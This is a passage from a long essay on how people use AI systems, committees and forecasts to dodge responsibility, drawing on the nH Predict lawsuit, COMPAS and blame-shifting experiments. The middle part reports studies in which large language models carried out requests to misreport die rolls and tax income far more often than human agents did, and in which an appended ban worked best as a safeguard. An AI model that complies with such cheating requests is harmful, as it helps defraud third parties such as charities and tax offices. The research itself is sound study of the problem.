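2. They make sure that some other person, process or thing helps to cause what happens in that area. The chair appoints the committee, and its vote ends the subject.
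3. They suggest, openly or not, that this other thing has morally relevant qualities, such as being neutral or reliable. By appointing a committee, the chair implies that it will weigh the evidence fairly.
4. In doing so, they obscure how much they caused the outcome themselves. The decision looks like the committee's.
5. As a result, they fail to account properly for something they are responsible for. The chair's colleagues hear about the committee and never learn her reasons.

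The chair has acted wrongly even if dropping phlogiston studies is an excellent idea, because she has deceived her colleagues about how the decision was made. They don't know she had real reasons, so they can't demand them, and she avoids answering for her own choice.

*The Responsibilities of Agents* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) compares her with a second chair, who also wants to drop the subject. The second chair knows that any full committee will vote to drop it, since hardly anyone in the department likes it, but she appoints one anyway because she believes in running the department democratically. She hasn't laundered anything, because she has to explain why she let a committee decide and can do so truthfully.

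Their colleagues might have trouble telling the two chairs apart, because they do almost the same thing. They would have acted differently, though, if the committee had unexpectedly voted to keep phlogiston studies. The second chair would have kept them, while the first would presumably have looked for another committee that would recommend cutting them.

### "The market is setting the price"

People can easily use forecasts to avoid responsibility because forecasts sound like reports about the world rather than anybody's choice. Rubel and colleagues discuss the ride-hailing company Uber, which charges higher "surge" fares when there are too few drivers for the passengers. Its app might tell drivers that New Year's Eve will probably have surge fares. Drivers turn up to earn more, but if enough of them come, fares stay normal. Uber's former chief executive, Travis Kalanick, said of surge pricing,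 "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price."

Uber is partly right to blame the market, since it doesn't control how many people want a ride. But Uber designed the pricing system and sent the messages, so a driver stuck in Times Square on ordinary fares can reasonably ask the company for an explanation. Rubel and colleagues conclude that Uber launders its agency when it blames the market. They don't say the same about the app's reminders that a driver is close to her earnings goal, because Uber openly says it uses these to keep people driving.

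### nH Predict

The dispute over nH Predict is a harder case because the two sides disagree about what happened. nH Predict compares a patient with similar past patients and predicts, among other things, how long she will stay in a nursing home. It belongs to naviHealth, a company that Medicare Advantage plans (private insurance plans that provide Medicare benefits) hire to manage patients' care after they leave the hospital. A subsidiary of UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020.

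Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a medical news site, investigated the program in a series that began in March 2023, and the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints their work. They describe Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. The program predicted that she could leave her nursing home after 16.6 days, and on the 17th day her insurer stopped paying. Her medical notes showed that she couldn't dress herself or go to the bathroom without help, but a naviHealth medical director had cited the 16.6 days when concluding that she no longer qualified for cover. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars.

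Walter had a different insurer, and his case came before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth. But the reporters also found a UnitedHealthcare patient, Dolores Millam, who had broken her leg. Her doctor had told her to stay off it for at least six weeks, but the program predicted a 15-day stay. She learned that her cover had ended a couple of days after the predicted date, and a judge later ruled that she should get full payment for her treatment. Both rulings were about whether the patient was entitled to care and didn't settle whether a program had taken the place of a doctor's judgement.

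In November 2023, patients and the estates of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth. They allege that it used an AI program, nH Predict, in place of doctors to make coverage decisions, regardless of what the patients' own doctors recommended, and that employees had to follow the program or risk being fired. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim assumed that these allegations were true, as judges do at that stage, to decide whether they would support a legal claim. He dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims continue because, according to UnitedHealth's policy documents, "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make the decisions, with no mention of AI.

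UnitedHealth Group denies the allegations. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that nH Predict helps staff and families plan, for example by arranging home care before a patient is discharged. It also says that only doctors can refuse cover, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the program.

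The first condition for agency laundering clearly holds, since UnitedHealth is responsible for its coverage decisions. The second probably holds too, based on the company's own account. UnitedHealth says that care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, use the predictions to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs to be in the nursing home. A patient whose review falls on day 16 can lose her coverage sooner than one whose review falls on day 30, so the program can help cause a refusal even if the doctor who signs it never sees the prediction.

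UnitedHealth also calls nH Predict "data-driven" and says it draws on past experience, which implies its predictions are relevant and reliable, as the third condition requires. When STAT investigated, naviHealth hadn't published any studies of how well the program worked in practice.

Whether the fourth condition is met depends on whose account is true. UnitedHealth says its doctors make the decisions, and if that is right, it has obscured nothing. But according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, STAT reported later in its series that the company set an overall target of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the length the program predicted, and that employees who didn't keep close to the predictions could be dismissed. If that is right, the managers who set the target largely decided how long patients stayed, and the forecast and the doctor's signature both hid this.

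UnitedHealth points to its doctors as responsible, though people usually imagine agency laundering as shifting responsibility to a machine. Rubel and colleagues think a person in the process can be used to launder agency just as well as a computer can. An example would be a doctor with no real freedom to disagree. She might also be in a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system she had little power to control.

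The fifth condition depends on whether patients could get a proper explanation. A hospital worker told STAT that when she asked insurers for one, they said it was "proprietary". A lawyer for patients said her clients never received the program's report, though naviHealth said it routinely shared the findings, if not the report itself. The plaintiffs also allege that when patients won an appeal, UnitedHealth immediately sent another refusal, and that it paid the few who got close to the end of the appeals process so that they could never take it to court. If true, this would be the clearest evidence of laundering, because the company would have deliberately kept people from getting an answer. Judge Tunheim relied on these allegations when he let the patients sue without finishing their appeals, but he didn't find that the allegations were true.

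Some figures in the case prove less than they seem to. The plaintiffs say that more than 90 per cent of appealed refusals are reversed, but people who appeal probably have stronger cases than people who don't. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) also objects that some of these figures seem to cover Medicare Advantage plans in general. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate report which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. But naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures as well as its program, so the increase doesn't show what effect the program had.

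In the same order, the court postponed deciding whether nH Predict is used to determine coverage. It ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how the program works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 October 2026 to disclose their experts, so there was still no verdict in early October.

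A verdict may not settle whether UnitedHealth laundered its agency, because the court is deciding only whether the company broke its contracts. If doctors signed every refusal but had no real choice, UnitedHealth could conceivably win on the wording of its policies and still have hidden who really made the decisions.

### The judge in Loomis

The Wisconsin judge who sentenced Eric Loomis had risk scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. He mentioned the scores but also gave his own reasons, including Loomis's behavior under earlier supervision. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the other factors independently supported it. The court told trial courts not to use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required reports containing them to include warnings about their limitations.

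Rubel and colleagues conclude that this was not agency laundering. The judge was responsible for the sentence, the scores may have influenced it, and using them implied that they were reliable, so the first three conditions plausibly hold. But the Supreme Court made clear that the sentence was the judge's decision and he had to be able to justify it without the scores.

They seem right about the rule but may be too generous to the judge. As they admit, he could have seen the scores first and then found reasons to match. His explanation would then have been sincere but incomplete. Requiring independent reasons can't prevent this, because a judge can nearly always find some. Still, he gave his reasons in court, where Loomis's lawyers could challenge them and other judges could review them.

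UnitedHealth similarly says in its defence that a professional made each decision on independent grounds. Its patients' lawyers are still trying to get the documents that would show whether this is true.

### Hiding from oneself

Marta can use a chatbot to avoid answering for her choice of job, even to herself, though nobody is likely to sue her over it. Suppose she is almost sure that she wants to leave, but is afraid of being out of work in two years and knowing that it was her own fault. If the chatbot's answer is to leave, she can say that she only followed its advice. She would find that answer almost as comforting if she learned that the chatbot was no better than chance, because she isn't really asking for information.

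The five conditions fit this case if Marta has the roles of both the chair and the colleagues. She is responsible for her choice, brings in a chatbot, treats it as impartial, and lets its answer obscure how much she already wanted to go. If she later asks herself why she left, she will remember the chatbot's advice and forget that she was tired of the hospital and took a risk.

She may also learn less from a mistake. Regret is unpleasant, but someone who regrets not reading a contract will probably read the next one. If Marta blames the chatbot, she learns only to try a different one.

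Wanting to avoid regret isn't wrong in itself. If Marta looks into the start-up's funding, works out how long her savings would last and then takes the job, she can reasonably tell herself afterwards that she did what she could, even if a chatbot helped her. Her comfort would come from having thought about the decision rather than from being able to say that she never made it.

People can deceive themselves even when the AI's answer is balanced. Marta could read three paragraphs of warnings and one encouraging sentence, and remember only the encouragement. In the same lecture, Sartre describes a young man who had failed at one thing after another and took this as a sign that God wanted him to join a religious order. Sartre says the young man alone decided what the sign meant, and could just as well have concluded that he should become a carpenter or a revolutionary.

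### Asking until it says yes

The chair had to know her colleagues well to pick a committee that would give her the verdict she wanted, whereas Marta can spend a few minutes rewording her question or trying other chatbots until she gets the answer she wants.

An invented example shows how little the result is worth. Suppose a chatbot says "go" to 70 per cent of the people who would be right to leave their jobs and to 30 per cent of those who would be wrong, and that each new conversation is independent of the last. If Marta asks once and it says "go", this is fairly good evidence, because the answer is more than twice as likely if leaving is right. But suppose she allows herself five tries and stops at the first "go". Her chance of getting one is

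1 − 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.998 if leaving is right

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83 if leaving is wrong

She will probably get a "go" whether leaving is right or wrong, so "I asked, and it told me to go" is now almost worthless as evidence. If she needed all five tries, she got four answers of "stay" and one of "go", which is nearly 13 times as likely when leaving is wrong as when it is right.

Answers from a single model aren't fully independent, because it may repeat the same mistake, so the full record would be weaker evidence than the same number of independent answers. Leaving out the unwelcome answers would still be misleading.

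Marta can also get the answer she wants on the first try by choosing how to word her question. "Why should I leave the hospital?" is likely to bring up reasons to leave, while "What could go wrong if I leave?" is likely to bring up risks. A company can do something similar by testing several forecasting systems and buying the one that supports its plans.

Asking more than once is also a sensible way to find out how much an answer depends on the wording. To do this honestly, Marta should decide in advance how many times to ask, then take every answer into account. If she would be embarrassed to show her sister the whole history, she has probably been asking until she got the answer she wanted.

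### Isn't following the best forecast responsible?

Defenders of AI forecasting can object that if a system predicts better than anyone else available, following it may be the most responsible thing to do. Suppose the manager of a care home gets a flood warning from a system with an excellent record and evacuates the residents. She isn't avoiding responsibility by relying on the system. If she ignored the warning because she wanted the decision to be her own, she would be putting her pride above the residents' safety.

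This objection is correct, so we can't use how closely someone follows a machine to measure how much they evade responsibility. The manager could act on every warning and still be fully answerable. Another manager could override the system half the time and still evade responsibility by mentioning it only when it supports what he already wanted to do.

It is more useful to ask whether the person can explain why they trusted this system on this question, and whether they accept the choice to use it as their own. The first manager can say that the system has predicted nearly all recent floods on that river, with few false alarms. If the river doesn't flood this time, she will tell the residents' families that she decided to act on the warning, and explain why.

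When people have to explain why they trusted a system on a particular question, it becomes clear if they used a good system for the wrong purpose. Houston's school district used a program called EVAAS to help decide which teachers to dismiss, and defended it as a reliable measure of pupils' progress. Rubel and colleagues reply that even if it was reliable, the district needed to know how much of that progress was due to each teacher. The American Statistical Association had pointed out that most studies find teachers have only a small effect on the test scores that such programs use. The district told teachers it was dismissing them because they were ineffective, which the scores may not have shown. Similarly, an accurate forecast of how long patients like Walter usually stay doesn't show whether she can get dressed.

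Someone can have good reasons for trusting a system and still disown the choice to use it. A loan officer may know exactly how accurate her bank's software is and still tell an applicant that "the computer" turned him down. She may not mean to mislead him. Johnston (2023), in *The Algorithm Decides*, argues that people often launder their agency innocently, when they describe an opaque system as if it were a person to make it easier to understand. The applicant then finds it harder to challenge the result, even if the loan officer meant well. Rubel and colleagues leave open how much unintentional laundering matters morally, but the loan officer surely deserves less blame than the chair.

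An organisation may also claim that its system was too opaque for anyone to have foreseen the harm, so no one is responsible. Rubel and colleagues think making this claim can itself be agency laundering, because someone chose to sell or use a system that nobody could predict.

People can fake good answers to both questions by praising the system's record after a success, or by saying after a failure that they never relied on it much. Reasons that someone wrote down before the outcome are therefore much better evidence. "I take full responsibility" is also easy to say, and means more from someone who told the people affected that she was using the system, answered their questions, and tried to put things right when it was wrong.

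Marta has no track record to justify trusting the chatbot's 70 per cent forecast, but she can still be honest about her decision. If her sister asks, she could say that she had no reliable forecast, that the chatbot helped her think of questions, and that she left because she was tired of the hospital and could afford to take the risk. Her sister might think these were bad reasons to leave, but she would be arguing with Marta about Marta's own reasons.

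## Do people use AI to escape blame, and does it work?

The department chair who hid behind her committee had to want cover, and her colleagues had to accept it. The same is true of anyone who hides behind a machine. Researchers have to test separately whether people want cover and whether others accept it, because people may seek cover that doesn't protect them, or may be blamed less after using a machine they chose for good reasons.

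Most of the evidence comes from games that people play for small sums of money. Some of the best of these involve no AI, but they show how blame shifts from one person to another, which gives us a baseline for comparison with machines.

### Handing the choice to another person

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four. Player A could split 20 points equally, or give 9 each to himself and player B and leave 1 for each of the two recipients. He could also make B choose instead. Afterwards, one of the recipients could give up a point to take up to seven points away from the others.

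When A chose the unfair split himself, recipients took an average of 4.27 points from him. When he handed the choice to B and B chose it, they took only 1.31 points from A and 3.96 from B. The As seem to have expected this. When recipients could punish, 56 per cent of As handed over the choice, compared with only 17 per cent when recipients couldn't. In another version with ten rounds, the As handed over the choice more often as they gained experience, and recipients continued to punish them lightly when they did.

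Some companies sell this kind of protection. Bartling and Fischbacher quote a turnaround firm's advertisement, which suggests that an interim executive can make the unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent leaders start with a clean reputation.

In another version, A could leave the choice to a computerised die that had a 40 per cent chance of picking the unfair split. When the die picked that split, A lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 when he chose it himself. The die protected him somewhat, but much less than a person did, perhaps because the recipients had nobody else to blame.

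Bartling and Fischbacher propose a measure of responsibility that fits much of this. Each player is responsible for an unfair split in proportion to how much their move raised its probability, and dice are assigned no responsibility. In the main experiment, 39 per cent of groups ended up with the unfair split, and the chance was 40 per cent once A had handed over the choice. A's move therefore raised the probability by one percentage point, and B's raised it by the remaining 60. Assuming recipients correctly guessed how people would play, this makes A responsible for about 2 per cent of the result. A received about a quarter of the two players' combined punishment, so recipients were harsher on him than the measure implies. The measure still predicted punishment across the different versions better than theories about unequal outcomes or unkind intentions did.

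By this measure, the chair is responsible for almost everything, because she picked a committee that was sure to vote her way. But people may not judge her like that. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) reports that players escaped some punishment by using a go-between, even when the go-between could choose only between two unfair splits. Recipients punished the go-between more when the go-between made that choice than when the first player made it directly. This closely resembles a moral crumple zone, except that the go-between takes blame for a person instead of a machine.

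Using a go-between can also lead to more punishment. In *Shifting blame*, Garofalo and Rott had either the decision-maker or a spokesperson announce how the money would be split. When it was possible to shift blame, recipients punished both of them more often and more heavily if the spokesperson announced an unfair split than if the decision-maker did. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to how the spokespersons delivered the news.

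People hand choices to others even when nobody can fine them for the result. Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’* describes experiments by Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Jaclyn Perrmann-Graham, in which people imagined booking a hotel room for a business trip. They were more likely to leave the choice to an office manager when booking for their boss than for themselves, especially when all the hotels were poor. Across several kinds of choice, people were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice for someone else as one for themselves. They delegated more if the boss would know who had chosen, but even when the boss would never find out, they still delegated more for the boss than for themselves. So they seem to have wanted to avoid feeling responsible as well as being blamed.

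According to the World Economic Forum's *With great power, comes great responsibility* (2016), the delegate's position mattered more than any skill at choosing hotels. People were less likely to delegate if they would still be officially responsible, and they avoided delegating to anyone of lower status. They didn't turn to flipping a coin either. This makes it hard to guess how they would treat an AI system. Like a coin, it can't hold an office or lose its job, but it can give reasons and sound like an expert.

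People want this relief for their own choices too. *Delegating Decisions*, by Steffel and Williams, reports eight experiments in which people delegated difficult choices regardless of how important the choice was or how much the delegate knew. They delegated because they expected they might regret their own decision. The prospect of a disappointing result wasn't enough by itself. Similarly, Marta would find a chatbot's "go" comforting even if the chatbot were no better than chance.

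### A dial marked "profit"

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. Participants saw ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two, and up to six cents for a six. An honest person would earn about 35 cents, and someone who always reported a six would earn 60.

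In a study of 597 people, some reported their own die rolls and others had a machine report for them. The researchers varied how people instructed the machine.

| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Own report | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| Explicit rules | Told the machine what to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| Training data | Picked one of three sets of examples: honest, sometimes inflated, or always six | About 50% |
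| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, participants who had a machine could choose whether to use it. The results were almost the same among those who used it.

The researchers hadn't expected the fall from 95 to 75 per cent. Telling a machine to report a six whenever the die shows a two is about as plain a lie as possible, but people seem to have found even this easier than reporting the false six themselves. Turning the dial towards profit is easier still, because a person doesn't have to say anything false and can tell himself that he didn't know what the machine would do. The people who picked training data probably did know what the machine would do. When the researchers asked a separate group what a machine would learn from each set of examples, the most common answers were right.

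Nobody was going to punish these participants or ask them to explain themselves. If vaguer instructions made cheating more comfortable, it was probably because they let participants think better of themselves.

Participants may also have reasonably taken the dial's "profit" setting as a sign that the researchers didn't mind anyone using it, whereas people who reported their own rolls were not offered an explicit option to lie. It is also hard to say how far someone has to turn the dial to be as dishonest as someone who lies about one roll. The researchers partly addressed this second problem by also comparing the numbers reported, and their main findings held.

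The second study gives some reason to doubt that people were trying to avoid blame. About half used the machine whether they had to instruct it with a dial or a list of rules, although Köbis and colleagues had predicted that the vaguer dial would attract more people. People did take the chance to cheat when the dial allowed it.

Real software often works like the dial. Köbis and colleagues mention a rent-setting program marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". In 2024 the US Justice Department sued the company behind it over alleged price-fixing. A landlord could use such a program without discussing rents with a competitor or asking how the program calculated its figures.

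### Would they ask a person to do the same?

These results compare cheating through a machine with cheating in person. Köbis and colleagues also tested whether people behave worse when they delegate to a machine than to a human. They had 390 people write instructions in their own words for both a human agent and an AI agent. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, similar to the share when people set explicit rules. People didn't clearly ask for more cheating from the AI than from the human (p = 0.12), though there may be a small effect that the study couldn't confirm.

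The researchers then ran a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, and 35 per cent of whatever they declared went to the Red Cross. On average, people wanted a human agent to declare 85.0 per cent of their income and an AI agent to declare 82.9 per cent. This difference is statistically significant and would matter to a tax office, but it is far smaller than the gap between using the dial and reporting one's own rolls. Most of the temptation seems to come from not having to tell the lie oneself and being able to give vague instructions, rather than from using a machine.

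The requests made to human and AI agents differed much less than the agents' responses. The human agents could earn a bonus for doing as they were told, but many still refused to cheat. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, reports that 42 per cent of human agents in the die game complied with requests to cheat as much as possible, compared with 93 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4. In the tax game, the figures were 26 and 61 per cent. A manager who wants an employee to falsify figures has to worry that the employee will refuse and remember the request. He has less reason to fear a refusal from a machine, though Köbis and colleagues point out that he may leave more evidence behind.

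The researchers also tested GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All four models came out in 2023 or 2024 and their makers have since replaced them several times, so the compliance rates are weak evidence of what a model would do in late 2026. But newer models weren't always better, as GPT-4 was the oldest of the four and the easiest to dissuade. The most effective safeguard was an outright ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's own instructions, but people who want to cheat are unlikely to add one.

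The findings about people should stay valid for longer. Seventy-four per cent of participants in both games said they would rather do the task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. This doesn't suggest that people are eager to use machines to avoid blame, at least when only a few cents are at stake.

A supplementary study found a larger difference between machines and people. Participants chose an agent after seeing what various agents had reported in the past, much as the chair chose her committee. They preferred dishonest agents of both kinds, but were more likely to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. They could predict from an agent's record what it would report, so they didn't have to ask for anything improper.

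People also delegate moral choices that involve no cheating. *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains* (Hüholt, 2026) reports two experiments in which 5,639 people could make a real decision about a donation or leave it to somebody else. More of them wanted to delegate when the delegate was an AI system than when it was a person. Delegating lowered perceived responsibility, and the drop was larger with AI. When the donation was real, participants also adjusted their beliefs about AI's abilities in a way that could justify delegating. Some participants may simply have thought that an AI system knew more about charities than they did, which would be a good reason to delegate.

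An older experiment by Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl, described in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018), found the opposite preference. People could entrust a decision that affected a third party to a person or to an algorithm that copied how people had behaved, and about 73 per cent chose the person. The two papers are ten years apart and used different tasks, so we can't tell from them whether people have changed their minds about machines.

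### Who gets the blame when the machine fails?

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, looked at how people judge someone who relied on a machine. At a German university, 149 people solved ten picture puzzles. Each then chose whether to base another participant's bonus on their own answers or on an agent's. For about half of them, the agent was another participant, and for the rest it was an algorithm that made mistakes as often as the participants did. The person whose bonus was at risk could raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to €4.

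After a wrong answer, people who had relied on another person got an average tip of €0.83, about the same as the €0.73 for people in that group who had used their own answers. People who had relied on the algorithm got €1.30, compared with €0.85 for those who had used their own answers. Recipients tipped generously in every case, so "avoiding punishment" here means getting a larger tip after a failure.

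This is thin evidence that relying on a machine reduces blame more than relying on a person does. The difference was statistically significant for the algorithm (p = 0.041) but not for the human agent, which doesn't show that the two effects differ. A rough calculation from the published averages and p-values gives a p-value of about 0.2 for the gap between them, so the gap could easily be due to chance. When the answer was right, people who had relied on the algorithm also received about 32 cents more than people who had used their own answers, though this wasn't statistically significant. Recipients may have slightly approved of using the algorithm whatever the outcome, rather than excusing people when it failed.

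Participants don't seem to have used the algorithm to escape blame, even if it did shield them from it. Fifty-six per cent relied on the algorithm and 46 per cent on the human agent, which is not a significant difference. They were more likely to delegate if they thought they had done badly on the puzzles, which is a good reason to delegate.

In Gogoll and Uhl's older experiment, by contrast, impartial observers could reward or punish people for their choice of agent. They rewarded those who chose a human more than those who chose a computer, regardless of the outcome. The results may differ because these observers had nothing at stake, while the recipients in the later experiment did. It is also possible that neither result would hold up in a larger study.

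Kirchkamp and Strobel asked decision-makers how responsible they felt for their choice. Their 399 participants in Jena played a game in which everyone could get 5 units, or the decision-makers could get 6 each and leave the recipient with 1. Some decision-makers chose alone, some with another person, and some with a computer that chose the unequal split as often as people had. When the decision was shared, the unequal split went through only if both deciders chose it.

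On a scale from 0 to 100, people felt about 14 points less responsible for the outcome when they shared the decision with another person than when they decided alone. Replacing that person with a computer changed the figure by only about 2 points, which is well within chance. Kirchkamp and Strobel had expected people to feel more responsible with a computer, because a computer can't really share responsibility. The result counts against the idea that sharing a decision with a machine makes people feel less responsible than sharing it with a person, but it suggests that the two may reduce the feeling about equally. Guilt hardly differed between the groups. An earlier conference version, *Sharing responsibility with a machine* (Strobel and Kirchkamp, 2017), had instead reported that having a machine partner strongly affected perceived responsibility.

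This doesn't directly contradict Feier and colleagues, because feeling responsible and being punished are different things. The chair could feel terrible even if her colleagues forgave her, and the reverse is also possible.

In other experiments, people judged the machine as well as its user. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) found that people thought even a basic AI assistant shared responsibility with its user, although they firmly saw it as a tool. An assistant that played an active part received more credit than blame. If that pattern holds elsewhere, people who rely on AI may share more of the praise with it than the criticism.

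Blaming the machine may not satisfy people for long. Eng and Yam, in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, report that people punish machines for wrongdoing but feel less sense of justice afterwards than when they punish a person. They might then look for a person to punish, even one who wasn't responsible. Feier and colleagues recall that after a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people attacked other self-driving cars and harassed passengers unconnected with her death.

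### Bail decisions in Kentucky

A participant in one of these games risks a few euros, but a judge deciding on bail risks damaging her career. If she releases someone who then commits a violent crime, newspapers may report it, but they rarely cover the people she jailed who would have done no harm.

The economist Alex Albright studied how recommendations affect judges' bail decisions in Kentucky in a working paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. A program rated the risk of releasing each defendant, and judges received a lenient recommendation in some cases but not in others. Albright used this difference to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the information about risk. She estimates that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 40 per cent in borderline cases.

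Albright's explanation is that judges take less of the blame for a mistake when they followed the recommendation. If a defendant is arrested again for a violent offence, the judge can point to it. Albright's results are consistent with this, but court records can't show what a judge was thinking. Judges may also have followed the recommendation because they trusted it, or because agreeing took less effort than disagreeing.

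Protection from blame could improve decisions. Suppose, in an invented example, that jailing a defendant before trial does 1 unit of harm and a violent crime does 20. The judge should jail only defendants whose chance of committing such a crime is above 5 per cent, since below that jail does more harm than it prevents. If she counts the damage to her own career as another 20, she will jail everyone above 2.5 per cent. Defendants between 2.5 and 5 per cent are then jailed only to protect her, and she would release them if a recommendation removed her fear of blame.

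A bad recommendation would protect the judge from blame just as well. If the program recommended releasing everyone with a risk below 15 per cent, she could follow it with as little worry, even though the people released would do more harm than jailing them would have done. Protection from blame therefore helps only if the recommendation is better than the decision she would make out of fear.

Some judges override recommendations that could shield them from blame, and they do so unevenly. In an earlier paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that Kentucky's judges were more likely to override the lenient recommendation for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that the state's reforms changed bail decisions at first, but judges gradually returned to their old habits. Any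 protection the recommendations offered wasn't enough to keep judges following them.

### Jurors and missed diagnoses

Doctors face a more formal kind of blame because patients can sue them. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer had 2,000 American adults read about a doctor who received treatment advice from an AI system and whose patient came to harm. The advice was either standard or unusual, and the doctor either accepted or rejected it. Participants judged him more favourably if he gave standard care, and also if he followed the AI. Accepting standard advice was therefore safer than rejecting it, but rejecting unusual advice to give standard care offered no similar protection.

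In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and decided whether he had met his duty of care. For the brain bleed, about 56 per cent sided with the patient when the radiologist hadn't used AI. When an AI system had also missed the bleed, 50 per cent did, which wasn't a significant change. When the AI had spotted it and the radiologist had disagreed, 73 per cent did. The results for lung cancer followed a similar pattern, at about 65, 64 and 79 per cent.

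In this experiment, AI did little to protect the radiologist from blame when its result matched his reading, and it increased the blame when the two differed. This could encourage doctors to go along with the AI. Suppose a radiologist knows that an AI program often mistakes old scars for tumours, and is fairly sure she is looking at a scar. If she overrules the program and is wrong, jurors will learn that it flagged a tumour. If she orders a biopsy to be safe, the patient has an unnecessary procedure and nobody sues. She would be deferring to the program without believing it, so training her to resist automation bias wouldn't help.

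Jurors can judge the radiologist more fairly if they know how often the program is wrong. When Bernstein and colleagues told participants that many of the AI's warnings were false alarms, fewer sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case. Disagreeing with a program that flags half of all healthy scans is much weaker evidence of carelessness than disagreeing with one that rarely flags a healthy scan.

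The two experiments are better evidence of people's first reactions than of what a court would decide. Participants in both read a short description and answered alone, whereas real jurors would hear witnesses, listen to lawyers on both sides argue about the AI, and debate the case with one another.

### What a few cents can show

The best-supported finding is that people can shift blame to another person by delegating a choice, and that some delegate for that reason. Bartling and Fischbacher tested this with real money. Delegation tripled when recipients could punish, and the pattern held over ten rounds. There is also strong evidence that people cheat more when they can give a machine a vague goal. Honesty fell from 95 to 15 per cent in two preregistered studies, which is too large a drop to be chance, although the dial used to set the goal may have suggested that cheating was allowed.

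Machines haven't been shown to protect decision-makers from blame better than other people do. The main evidence that they do is the 44-cent result in Feier and colleagues' experiment, but Gogoll and Uhl's observers preferred people who had chosen a human. Albright's study of judges is the best evidence from outside the laboratory because their decisions had serious consequences, but she had to infer their motives.

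The stakes in the games were very low. Player A in Zurich could gain 12 Swiss francs from an unfair split, and a participant who always reported a six could expect to gain 25 cents. Köbis and colleagues note that people who cheat in such die games are also more likely to dodge fares and sell deceptively. But someone who would cheat for 25 cents might refuse to cut off a patient's care, and an executive whose bonus depends on cutting it off has much more to gain from avoiding blame than any participant did.

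The games also differ from ordinary life because players mostly can't question one another. A recipient in Zurich could take seven points from player A but couldn't ask him why he had left the choice to B. Patients, voters and sisters can ask such questions, and "the computer decided" may sound much less convincing when they ask who switched it on and what that person told it to do. A useful experiment would let the people who lost out question the decision-maker before choosing a punishment.

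## Is it ever right to let a machine carry the burden of a choice?

The department chair was responsible for dropping phlogiston studies whether or not her colleagues blamed her. But some philosophers think machines can do harm for which nobody is responsible, and one of them argues that we should sometimes welcome this lack of responsibility.

### The lift on the 34th floor

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the idea that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they can control. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user along with the instructions, which explain what the machine will do. Someone who burns his house down with a candle is responsible because everybody knows how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Sometimes nobody is responsible, as when a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle through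 a sandstorm on Mars, with a 20-minute radio delay, and it falls into a hole. We call that an accident, and society bears the cost.

Matthias thinks machines that learn don't fit this scheme. He imagines an office building whose lifts analyze traffic and adjust their own program. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. No user gave a wrong command. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted the delay, because the lifts had changed since it installed them. More careful programming wouldn't have ruled it out either, because the lifts learn by trial and error while in use, which makes some errors unavoidable.

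Neural networks are also hard to inspect. They store what they have learned as a mass of numbers, so a programmer can't look for a faulty line of code as she could in older software. People often can't supervise them, either. Matthias mentions a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist to check its work. He concludes that we must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that they will do harm for which we can't justly hold anyone responsible.

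Matthias's argument shows that nobody could have predicted the particular failure, but somebody may still have controlled the risk. The cancer program's designers made it lean towards false alarms because missing a cancer is worse, and a healthy patient who got a frightening diagnosis can ask them to defend that choice. Matthias says a success rate doesn't settle who is responsible, because even if 97 per cent of lifts run almost perfectly, any given lift may not. But a landlord who installs the lifts knowing about the other 3 per cent has accepted that risk and can explain why.

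### Is there really a gap?

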